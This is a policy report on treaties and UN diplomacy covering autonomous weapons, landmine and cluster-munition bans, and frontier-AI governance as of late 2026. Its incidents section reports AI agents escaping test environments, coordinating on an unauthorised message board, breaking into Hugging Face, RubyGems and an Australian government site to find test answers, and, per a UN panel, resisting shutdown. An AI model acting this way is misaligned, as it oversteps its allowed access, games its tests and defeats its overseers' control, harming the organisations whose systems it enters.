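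In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a way for inspectors to check disputed strikes. An army would store the sensor images and operator's commands from every strike in a file, and give a treaty organisation a short digital fingerprint calculated from that file. If another state disputed the strike, inspectors could ask for the file and check it against the fingerprint, which would not match if the file had been altered. Military secrets would stay private until a dispute arose. The method cannot reveal a strike that the army never recorded, or show that the original record was genuine.

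Some weapons treaties have no inspectors. The CCW's ban on blinding lasers has none, and no army is known to have used such a laser in war since the ban. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 also has none, but the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme after joining it. Armies would be far more tempted to break a ban on autonomous drones than the ban on blinding lasers, because such drones can keep working when the enemy jams their radio links.

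## Would a weapons treaty work without the United States and Russia?

Governments that want a treaty on autonomous weapons can write one outside the CCW, where no single state could block it, as they did for antipersonnel mines in 1997 and nuclear weapons in 2017. The mine ban changed the behaviour of some armies whose governments never joined it, but no nuclear power has given up a warhead because of the nuclear ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons would probably have less effect than the mine ban, because armies value these weapons more and outsiders would find it harder to prove that one had been used.

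### Two routes out of the CCW

One route is a stand-alone process, in which a government invites others to negotiations it hosts. The host and its partners pay for the meetings and announce their aim in advance, so governments that reject it tend to stay away. The organizers also set the voting rules, usually allowing two-thirds of participants to adopt a text. Canada used this route for mines and Norway for cluster munitions, which are bombs and shells that scatter many smaller explosives.

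The other route is a General Assembly resolution that convenes a conference open to all 193 members. More than 60 members that have never joined the CCW could vote there. Opponents could also attend and try to weaken the draft. The resolution also has to allow decisions by vote, because a consensus rule would let a single state block the treaty, as it can in the CCW talks in Geneva.

Human Rights Watch recommended leaving the CCW by one of these routes in 2022. After the conference of November 2026, Løvold concluded that states serious about the subject would now have to pursue rules to protect people from AI weapons "elsewhere". Governments have been more cautious. Even the seven countries that wanted a treaty within a year proposed to negotiate it in the CCW (Løvold, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, 2026). Ministers and UN officials made the same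 choice at a New York forum in September, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Government leaders call for treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons* (2026). By 5 December no government appeared to have announced a rival process.

Supporters of a treaty have some reason to wait, because the CCW's experts have a mandate until 2028 and a government that walks out now could be blamed for wrecking the talks. But they could prepare an alternative while they wait. Austria already hosted a conference on autonomous weapons in April 2024, which delegates from more than 140 countries attended. The Assembly's disarmament committee will normally return to the subject in October 2027. If the Assembly then called a conference that worked as fast as the one on nuclear weapons, a text would be ready by mid-2028, before the CCW's parties meet to consider their experts' report.

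The UN has also begun wider discussions on military AI, which *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes as a new forum. These could cover software that suggests targets to people, which a treaty on autonomous weapons would leave out. However, they are not treaty negotiations, and small delegations may struggle to attend both these discussions and the talks on autonomous weapons.

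### Four treaties made without a great-power veto

| Treaty | Route | Launch to adoption | Adoption to entry into force | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty, 1997 | Stand-alone, led by Canada | 11 months | 17 months | 162 (November 2026) |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions, 2008 | Stand-alone, led by Norway | 15 months | 26 months | 111 after Lithuania left in March 2025 |
| Arms Trade Treaty, 2013 | General Assembly, after two consensus conferences failed | Over 6 years | 21 months | More than 110 (2025) |
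| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | General Assembly conference with voting | Under 7 months | 42 months | More than 70 (2025) |

The mine ban began after the CCW's parties tightened their rules on mines in May 1996 but failed to ban them. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited governments to return to Ottawa in December 1997 to sign a ban that nobody had yet written. The United States joined the final talks in Oslo and asked for an exception for Korea and a delay before the main duties applied. The other governments refused, and the United States withdrew. It could not stop the treaty, although the same objections would have blocked it in the CCW.

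Norway followed this example in November 2006, when the CCW's parties would not agree to negotiate on cluster munitions. By the end of 2023, members of the resulting convention had destroyed all their declared stocks, which contained some 179 million small explosives. Russia and the United States did not join it. Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions in their war, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

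The Arms Trade Treaty regulates arms exports but does not ban any weapon. A state must refuse a sale if it knows that the buyer would use the arms for genocide or attacks on civilians. The United States had insisted on consensus, which greatly slowed the negotiations. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the final draft, and five days later the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Russia abstained and has never joined. The United States signed, but President Trump announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. China also abstained but joined in 2020, which shows that a great power can still join later if a treaty is adopted without its support. The treaty's effect on arms sales is hard to measure because governments judge the risks of each sale themselves and many members do not file their yearly reports.

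The nuclear ban was the fastest to negotiate and has had the least effect. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the talks, as did nearly all of NATO, and 122 states adopted the text without them. No nuclear-armed state has joined since, and several are enlarging their arsenals. A large majority of states can therefore produce a treaty within months and still have no visible effect on the armies it is mainly meant to restrain.

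### What the mine ban changed

The Mine Ban Treaty forbids its members to use, make, stockpile or trade antipersonnel mines. It has no standing inspectorate and relies mainly on members' own reports. Even so, 94 members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, according to *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the yearly survey by the International Campaign to Ban Landmines. Only Greece and Ukraine still had stocks to destroy, long after Greece's 2008 deadline and Ukraine's 2010 deadline.

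More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines. By 2025 the campaign listed 12 possible producers, all outside the treaty, and only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea seemed to be actively producing or developing them. Open trade between governments had almost stopped. However, the American ban on exports dates from 1992, before the treaty, so the treaty did not cause it.

The best evidence that a treaty can influence outsiders is the changed behavior of states that never joined. The United States has barely used antipersonnel mines since the Gulf War of 1991. In 1999 the campaign's researchers estimated that states outside the treaty held about 160 million mines. Their recent estimates are below 50 million. Some of those states have since joined, and the early figure for China was little more than a guess, so the real drop among states that stayed outside was smaller. Laos, which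 has not joined, promised in November 2024 to report voluntarily on its mines.

This restraint has weakened. In November and December 2024 the Biden administration announced two transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine, contrary to its own 2022 policy. The ICBL found that Iran had advertised mines for export. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022, and Myanmar's army has laid them every year since the ICBL's first survey in 1999.

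Recorded deaths and injuries from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 3,500 in 2013, then rose to 6,279 in 2024. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) gives a figure of 6,929 for 2025. Myanmar and Syria, which never joined the treaty, accounted for half of the 2025 total. Casualties also rise and fall with wars, and nobody can say how many people would have died without the treaty. But the concentration of casualties in two countries outside it is at least consistent with membership protecting civilians.

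Armed groups are a separate weakness, because a treaty among states could not stop people from making mines out of ordinary materials. Improvised mines, mostly home-made devices that explode when someone touches them, caused 2,077 of the casualties in 2024, about a third. Autonomous drones could present the same problem, since a small group can buy the airframe, camera and processor in shops and copy the software.

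### The governments that left

Five countries that border Russia have left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left on 27 December 2025, Finland on 10 January 2026 and Poland on 20 February 2026. They were the first to leave since the treaty took effect in 1999. Lithuania had already become the first country to leave the Convention on Cluster Munitions, on 6 March 2025. The other four had never joined that convention.

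The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states gave two reasons in a joint statement of March 2025: military threats to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had "significantly increased", and they wanted to give their forces "flexibility and freedom of choice". Lithuania's government had similarly argued that cluster munitions would be useful against a mass attack by an enemy that also used them. Finland's prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to prepare in a more versatile way.

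Their armed forces had been less keen to leave. The ICBL reports that Latvia's army advised against withdrawal in January 2024, when its commander said there were "far more efficient and modern weapon systems than landmines". In December 2024, Estonia's commander told parliament that the country had no current need to leave. In 2022, the Finnish forces had not considered mines a critical capability. The armies may have changed their minds as the war went on, but the governments seem to have acted at least partly to reassure voters and send Russia a signal.

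Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because the treaty does not allow a withdrawal to take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced that it was suspending the treaty until the war ended. Its draft law called Russia's invasion a fundamental change of circumstances. The ICBL considers the suspension unlawful, because the treaty applies "under any circumstances" and allows no reservations. The campaign's next survey found that Ukraine had been using mines.

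Despite the departures, the treaty has not collapsed. Norway, which also borders Russia, has stayed, and 26 of NATO's 32 members are still parties. Lebanon joined in 2026 "in the midst of a crisis", according to Human Rights Watch's *Lebanon Joins Mine Ban Treaty* (2026). The demining charity MAG reports in *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) that deminers destroyed 115,000 antipersonnel mines in 2025.

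But the withdrawals are a bad sign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Governments left the mine treaty even though their generals had recently said they could do without mines. They would have a much stronger motive to leave a treaty that denied them drones their generals consider essential. Negotiators could slow such departures by requiring a longer notice period than the mine treaty's six months, though that might discourage nervous governments from joining.

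### Would stigma work on autonomous weapons?

The mine treaty influenced countries outside it mainly through stigma. Campaigners made mines shameful, so a government that used them damaged its reputation even if it had broken no treaty. Mines were easier to stigmatize because they are distinct objects that people can photograph, and their victims were often farmers and children hurt long after a war. Most armies also lost little by giving them up. A 1996 ICRC study of their use in past wars, endorsed by dozens of military officers, found that their value was limited.

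An autonomous drone looks like a piloted one, so a government accused of using an autonomous drone could say an operator had chosen the target. The same software has uses that few people would condemn, such as shooting down incoming missiles or steering a rescue drone. A campaign against autonomy in general would have to persuade the public to see one setting in a drone's software as shameful, but not the drone itself.

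The greater difference is military value. Autonomy helps drones withstand jamming and lets an army control more of them with fewer people. The armies that lead in the technology would lose the most from a ban, so in this respect autonomous weapons are more like nuclear weapons than mines. They are also much cheaper than nuclear weapons, so a ban would require more countries to give up weapons they could realistically have.

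Stigma is more likely to work against autonomous weapons that target people. The Mine Ban Treaty defines an antipersonnel mine as one designed to explode from the "presence, proximity or contact of a person", and the ICRC uses almost the same words in its proposed ban on autonomous attacks on people. Such a mine is in effect a simple autonomous weapon, and 162 states have renounced it. The public can easily understand a ban on drones that search for people. Armies would still give up something useful, since infantry are among the main targets of drones in Ukraine.

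### Suppliers, allies and finance

A treaty can affect countries that reject it by restricting the companies and governments they depend on. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty may not "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what it forbids. A similar clause on autonomous weapons could stop a member's companies from supplying the United States, or any other country, with targeting software or sensors for a banned weapon.

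Pressure on suppliers has worked before, even in a country outside the landmine treaty. In the 1990s Human Rights Watch named dozens of American companies whose parts had ended up in mines. Seventeen of them, including the chip maker Motorola, promised to stop supplying mine producers. The parts were ordinary electronics with many civilian uses, so such pressure can work even on suppliers of dual-use parts. But a drone maker can buy a suitable camera and processor from many sellers, who often do not know where the parts will go.

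Allies that join a treaty can also limit what the United States does. The United States removed the antipersonnel mines it had stored in Norway after Norway joined the treaty banning them. If several NATO members banned autonomous attacks on people, the alliance would have to plan operations without such attacks or without those members. However, software is easier to hide than a store of mines, and allies who fear Russia may not want to press the United States. The cluster munition convention also expressly lets its members fight alongside states that use the weapons.

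Financial pressure helped curb cluster munitions. About a dozen countries have banned investment in companies that make them, and many banks and pension funds exclude such companies voluntarily. Textron, the last American producer, announced in 2016 that it would stop, citing falling orders and the political difficulty of getting exports approved. But cluster munitions were a small part of Textron's business, while autonomy is the main product of some new military technology companies, which have the Pentagon as a rich customer. Investors could more easily get these companies to drop one banned feature than to give up autonomy altogether.

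### Would it restrain only the scrupulous?

Opponents argue that law-abiding democracies would give up a useful weapon while their enemies kept it. Russia's use of mines against Ukraine, which had joined the treaty banning mines and destroyed millions of its own, strengthens this argument. Autonomy is also so hard to check that a government could not be sure other members were complying.

Supporters can reply that the laws of war have never depended entirely on the enemy's good behaviour. An army may not murder prisoners even if the other side does. Most governments accept this for acts they consider wrong in themselves, but much less readily for weapons they think they need to survive. The objection is therefore strong against a broad ban on autonomy, but weaker against a ban on uses that careful armies already avoid, such as releasing a drone to hunt people in a town.

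The treaty's effect would also depend on which other states joined. China, Iran, Israel and Türkiye all make and export military drones. If some of them accepted limits, buyers in many smaller wars would find banned weapons harder to get, regardless of what the United States and Russia did. A treaty with a hundred members might still cover few of the major factories if all four stayed out. China's late entry to the Arms Trade Treaty is a modest reason to hope it would join, but its abstention in October 2026 did not commit it to anything.

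## What has the UN done about frontier AI, and what do the great powers accept?

No UN body is negotiating a treaty on frontier AI. Governments have instead created a panel of scientists to study AI and a yearly meeting to discuss it. In September 2026 the Security Council heard the heads of leading AI companies warn that the technology could endanger humanity. China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance. The United States rejects global governance of AI but has opened its own talks with China.

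### A compact, a panel and a dialogue

In 2024 governments could still agree on AI in the General Assembly. In March they adopted an American resolution on safe AI, with more than 120 co-sponsors, and in July a Chinese one on helping developing countries build AI skills, with more than 140. Mills (2026), in *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, reports that nobody opposed either resolution, but both were only recommendations.

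In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding declaration on digital technology, at the Summit of the Future. In it they promised to create a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. The General Assembly set up both in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, but limited them to non-military uses. Neither can examine an army's use of a frontier model to plan air strikes, even if thousands of companies rely on the same model. Advisers to the Secretary-General had also proposed a global fund for AI, which does not exist yet.

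The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence has 40 members from every region, who serve as individuals and do not represent their governments. Their three-year term began in February 2026, when the Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped invent modern AI, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

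The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence's *Preliminary Report* (2026) describes its mandate as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The panel's members can tell governments how strong the evidence for a danger is, but they cannot recommend a ban or a treaty. They also cannot make a company hand over data or let them test an unreleased model. The UN's climate panel works under a similar rule, and governments still drew on its first report, published in 1990, when they negotiated the 1992 climate convention.

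The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. It is meant to let governments, companies and researchers compare experience. Under resolution 79/325 the co-chairs summarise the discussion, so the Geneva meeting could not produce rules. Two days is also little time for 193 governments, whose speeches would take about 16 hours at five minutes each. The Dialogue meets again in New York in May 2027. Governments are then supposed to look for common ground on priorities, in time for a review of the Compact during the Assembly's 2027–28 session.

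### What the scientists have reported

The panel published its preliminary report in July 2026. Much of it concerns AI agents, models that use tools such as a web browser to carry out tasks on their own. Rudaw quotes the main warning: "There are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions". The scientists added that evidence of such violations was accumulating and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down.

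Without a guarantee that AI agents will obey, a government cannot simply trust a company's assurance that they will. This is a good reason for outside testing, though it does not show that a disaster is likely. The panel also said that policymakers need solid evidence to regulate AI well, and that researchers are struggling to produce it as fast as the technology changes, according to GDN Online. Guterres nevertheless urged governments to act. "My message to governments is simple: do not wait," he said at the launch, as UN News (2026) reported.

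The panel is also publishing short briefs on particular subjects between its main reports. One appeared as the General Assembly opened in September and dealt with misaligned agents, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarises the brief's account of the summer's most serious known case. A swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

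### The incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents were in Hugging Face's systems from 9 to 13 July, looking for the answers to an internal test they were taking. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions over the five days, or one every 25 seconds. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that OpenAI has also confirmed its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, which distributes software packages. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' real systems during similar tests.

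These cases led France to call a Security Council meeting. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, gave his reasons afterwards in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026). He pointed out that both companies had already promised to make their models more secure, and that it would be naive to assume governments had heard of every incident.

The Australian case supports his second point. On the day the Council met, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government website holding health statistics in June and reached public and non-public information. France had planned the meeting before this announcement, but the timing made the warnings harder to dismiss. The Australian government had learned of the intrusion only in September, and no AI treaty required OpenAI or the United States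 to tell it sooner.

### The Security Council on 23 September

The Security Council had discussed AI before. Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) lists formal meetings in July 2023, under the British presidency, and in December 2024, under the American presidency. South Korea planned another for September 2025. The 2026 meeting was the first to focus on the safety of increasingly capable systems, including the risk that people lose control of them.

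France argued that AI was the Council's business because it makes knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses easier to obtain in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Liberia's ambassador said more broadly that any technology affecting war, sovereignty and geopolitical stability was "squarely within the purview of the Council", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

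The Security Council can give binding orders only in response to a threat to the peace or something worse. A break-in at one company by another company's agents probably falls short of that. An epidemic started with an AI model's help could qualify, since in 2014 the Council declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to peace and security.

Bengio spoke first and criticized the companies whose chief executives spoke next. He told the Council that the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human". He rejected the companies' argument that competition forces them to hurry: "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can." He wanted countries to agree on what counts as an AI incident and to report incidents through a shared system.

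The executives asked for much the same. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) gives the details.

- Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted states to be able to check what frontier models can do and whether others are keeping their commitments.
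- Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted common standards for measuring models' abilities and risks, and secure channels for sharing news of threats.
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested that companies should have to share complete records of what their agents do.

All four speakers asked for some way to report or disclose incidents, so this is the most plausible subject for a first agreement. Delangue also worried, more than the others, that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026) reported that his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Rules that make models refuse dangerous requests can therefore also hinder people trying to repel an attack.

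The governments then repeated familiar disagreements. Barrot compared AI with the atom and called for common rules within the UN. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to make AI safety central to the G20, the group of large economies, when Britain chairs it in 2027, and to seek a single set of global standards there. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, answered that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or "to constrain it with new global governance structure", quoted in Borenstein and Peltz (2026), *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*.

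Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI but wanted each state to decide how, according to Xinhua's report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). He also insisted that international talks stay between governments and proceed by consensus. Russia took the same position on autonomous weapons. In both cases, consensus would let it keep a veto over any common rule.

The meeting was a briefing, so the Council did not vote on a resolution. Barrot called it the first stage of an effort to regulate AI that would take time but could not be reversed. That was optimistic, since one permanent member had just told the Council that it opposed the idea.

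### The vote in the Second Committee

Two months later the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economics and development, divided over a much less ambitious Russian draft. The committee approved it on 24 November by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. If the Assembly adopts the draft, it would affirm the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss non-military AI for development. The draft also covers support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, but it contains no limits on frontier models.

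EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports the objections. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, argued that the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was meant to influence a separate UN process on digital policy, probably the review of the Global Digital Compact, before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, which also spoke for Australia and New Zealand, said its objections were mainly procedural.

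Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given to the panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

The vote is a poor measure of which countries want the UN to govern AI, though *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presents the result as a victory over the West. In the Security Council, France had just asked for common rules, while Russia had asked for each country to set its own. European governments could reasonably support the panel without wanting Russia to write the resolution about it.

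The vote shows how little agreement was left after the unopposed resolutions of 2024. Russia's draft received 79 of the 136 votes cast for or against, and a treaty conference under the usual two-thirds rule would have required 91. The draft will probably still pass in the full Assembly, where a resolution of this kind normally needs only a simple majority. The plenary vote had apparently not taken place by 5 December, since Mills (2026), in *UN AI Vote Splits 79-57 as China Backs UN Rules*, still described only the committee's decision on 2 December.

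### What the United States accepts

In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, which he called "super intelligence". Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) also quotes him as saying, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." A week earlier, Trump had called the idea that AI could destroy humanity a hoax, according to the AFP report in Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l’ONU la semaine prochaine* (2026).

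This is a change from 2024, when American diplomats wrote the Assembly's first resolution on AI. Kratsios warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The United States will therefore discuss AI and offers to share the benefits with allies and partners, but it objects when the talks might produce an institution or a rule that constrains its companies. The government is not simply repeating what the industry wants, since the heads of two of those companies had asked the Council for international standards the day Kratsios spoke.

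Washington's argument has some merit. The United States leads in frontier AI, and a slow negotiation among 193 states could give it obligations that its rivals would evade. That is a reason to oppose badly designed limits, but not to refuse a duty to warn a country whose computers an American agent has entered. The United States seems to accept this in its dealings with China.

### What China accepts

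China's ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Security Council that AI should be "a shared asset for all humanity" and warned against great powers that use it to seek "digital hegemony". He wanted more cooperation on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may copy and adapt, and public oversight of technology companies. In its Xiong'an Vision, published in October, China again asked for AI rules centred on the UN.

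In July 2026 China also founded its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai with 29 signatories, mostly low- and middle-income countries. According to Mills, it concentrates on development and technology transfer, and less on safety and rights than Western initiatives do. Its appeal to poorer countries is easy to understand. The UN's envoy for digital technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, has said that researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 advanced AI processors. In 2024 the UN's advisory body found that 118 countries, most of them developing, belonged to none of seven major initiatives on governing AI.

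It is harder to say what China would accept for itself. China already regulates algorithms and training data at home and requires companies to label AI-generated content, so it has no general objection to rules. But it risks little by supporting UN governance while American opposition keeps any strict proposal from succeeding. Agreeing to let foreign inspectors examine Chinese models or data centres would be much stronger evidence that China would accept strict international rules for itself, and neither Fu's speech nor the founding of the new organisation commits it to that.

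### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, just after the Security Council meeting, and again in Shenzhen in November. Before the first summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned a possible "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. The United States then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

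The Shenzhen summit produced less that outsiders can check. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) compares the two governments' accounts, and *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) covers Bessent's claim about military decisions.

| Summit | Point | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| September, Washington | Regular dialogue on AI | American announcement |
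| September, Washington | Channel for AI incidents | American announcement |
| November, Shenzhen | AI should stay "always under human control" | China's account of the talks |
| November, Shenzhen | Some "joint guardrails" are needed | Trump's remarks, without details |
| November, Shenzhen | Humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI | Bessent's remarks; in no written statement released after the talks |

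None of these points is a treaty, so a later president could drop any of them without breaking one. The claim about military decisions would be the most important if it were firm. In November 2024 Xi and President Biden agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments put this in their written accounts. Bessent's version goes much further because it would cover every military decision made with AI. But without an agreed text, nobody can tell whether "involved" means approving each strike or only setting up the system in advance.

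### Would a bilateral deal displace a UN treaty?

The United States and the Soviet Union kept some arms agreements between themselves and later opened others to all states. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, they agreed to set up a direct communications link, the "hotline". In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the three governments had negotiated in under two weeks. They opened the treaty to all states, and more than a hundred joined.

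The Non-Proliferation Treaty also began with the two superpowers. In August 1967 they presented identical drafts to a disarmament committee in Geneva, where other countries obtained changes, including a promise of negotiations on disarmament. The General Assembly endorsed the revised text in 1968. By contrast, the only other states that ever joined a treaty limiting American and Soviet long-range missiles were Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which had inherited Soviet missiles. The last such treaty, New START, expired in February 2026.

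The United States and the Soviet Union opened an agreement to other countries when they needed those countries to comply too. A ban on spreading nuclear weapons was of little use unless many states joined, but the two superpowers could count each other's missiles without help. If AI follows this pattern, a duty to report incidents could well extend beyond the United States and China, because an escaped AI agent can enter a computer anywhere. So could a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The two countries might prefer to keep any agreement limiting the size of their own models bilateral, at least while no other country's companies are close to matching them.

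There is also a precedent for reporting accidents. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accident that risked a nuclear explosion. Within five months of the Chernobyl reactor disaster of April 1986, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries, and both superpowers signed it. The disaster did more than the 1971 agreement to bring the convention about, but the two countries had already accepted the principle of reporting accidents.

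A working channel might displace a treaty by removing some of the pressure for one. The United States could warn China of an escaped agent without telling Australia. Other countries would also have had no say in the arrangement and may refuse to join it later. France and China rejected the 1963 test ban, which other countries had written, and kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The countries left out today include some with their own AI companies, and some are already working in coalitions, as Singapore's proposal and a Finnish-Norwegian declaration show.

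For now, there is no UN treaty for the bilateral talks to displace. The talks are also the only AI negotiations that the present American government has joined willingly, so they are more likely to prepare binding rules than to prevent them. But the Cold War agreements that other states joined had written texts, and third countries cannot sign an American announcement about a channel. Washington and Beijing would first have to define what counts as an incident and set a deadline for reporting it. Other governments can ask for the same warnings at the Dialogue in New York in May 2027.

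## What treaties on frontier AI have been proposed?

Governments have proposed only to explore a treaty on frontier AI. The detailed plans come from researchers and campaigners, and differ widely in what they would require of states. A framework convention would first set principles and create institutions, leaving most duties to later protocols. Some other plans would require states to stop certain kinds of AI work, while others would require them to regulate their companies to a common standard or lose trade. The Council of Europe has already finished a treaty on AI, but its exemptions cover much of what worries people about frontier models.

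The Center on International Cooperation notes that AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements in the General Assembly's September 2026 debate, up from five statements four years earlier. Two of those speakers, from Singapore and Türkiye, raised the idea of a convention.

### Singapore's framework convention

On 26 September 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the Assembly that states should explore "the idea of a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards". According to *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026), he was concerned that people could lose control of autonomous systems, that rogue actors could use AI to make biological weapons, and that AI could disrupt politics and the economy. He wanted rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems may do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave. He did not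 want a pause, which he thought superpower rivalry and the money at stake had already made impossible.

A day earlier, at the Asia Society in New York, Balakrishnan had asked "Do we need a UN convention on AI?" and cited the treaties on the law of the sea and climate change as examples, according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). The 1982 law of the sea convention settled hundreds of detailed rules in one package and set up its own tribunal, while the 1992 climate convention stated general aims, created institutions and left binding emission limits for later. Singapore's call for a framework convention was closer to the climate convention.

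On 22 September, President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye said that a common legal framework was long overdue and that work on an "International AI Convention" should speed up, according to Haberler's *Cumhurbaşkanı Erdoğan'dan BM Genel Kurulu'nda yapay zeka çağrısı* (2026). No UN body was negotiating such a convention at the time. Türkiye has been much warier of binding rules in the talks on autonomous weapons, where it has an arms industry to protect.

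A framework convention usually requires its parties to share information and report on what they are doing. It also sets up a regular conference of the parties, a secretariat and often a scientific body. The conference negotiates protocols, and each state decides whether to ratify each one. A convention on AI might begin with a protocol on reporting incidents and add another on testing models a few years later. A state that didn't ratify the testing protocol could still belong to the convention and report incidents.

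The treaties on the ozone layer are the best evidence that this method works. The Vienna Convention of 1985 set no limits on chemicals. Two years later the Montreal Protocol restricted the main gases that destroy ozone, and every UN member has since joined it. If its parties cannot reach consensus, they can vote to tighten the limits on chemicals the protocol already covers. The vote requires a two-thirds majority that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries, and the change then binds all parties without a new round of ratifications. A similar rule would let the parties to an AI treaty update its computing thresholds.

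The strongest argument for starting this way is that states can join before they agree on how dangerous AI is. Their scientists and diplomats then have a permanent place to work that out, and a great power gives up little by taking part. But membership therefore shows very little about whether a government will accept limits, since it might ratify the convention and attend every conference while refusing every protocol.

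The CCW is a treaty of this kind, and its parties have not adopted a new protocol since 2003. The climate convention's members never agreed on a voting rule for substantive decisions, so they still work by consensus. The United States signed but never ratified their first protocol with binding emission limits, adopted in Kyoto in 1997, and Canada later withdrew from it. Ozone was an easier problem than frontier AI because a few companies made the chemicals and some were close to having substitutes, whereas no AI company has a harmless substitute for its best model.

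Negotiators could reduce this risk by having the convention itself provide for majority voting, set a date for the first protocol, and impose one firm duty, such as reporting serious incidents. These terms would make the convention harder to negotiate, but it would have some value even if no protocol followed.

### The declaration led by Finland and Norway

Finland and Norway issued a joint call on frontier AI on 21 September 2026. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 leaders as its first signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. None of the Security Council's five permanent members was on the list, although France chaired the Council's meeting on AI two days after the call.

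Reports differ on the total, which rose as other leaders endorsed the text. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the Commission on 22 September.

The declaration makes three requests:

- Companies should develop safety protocols that include "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks.
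- Governments and regional organisations should coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN members should explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

The text calls on companies to adopt mandatory testing but does not name anyone who would make it mandatory. It calls on states only to explore an institution, and it does not mention a treaty. Garekar overstates the text by describing it as a call for binding international oversight.

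The phrase about capability thresholds is the most original part. Under it, governments would meet when a model could do certain things, such as break into well-defended computers without help, however much computing power its developers had used. Such a threshold would not go out of date when training became more efficient. But someone has to build and test a model before anyone knows that it has crossed the threshold, whereas a developer can estimate computing power before training starts.

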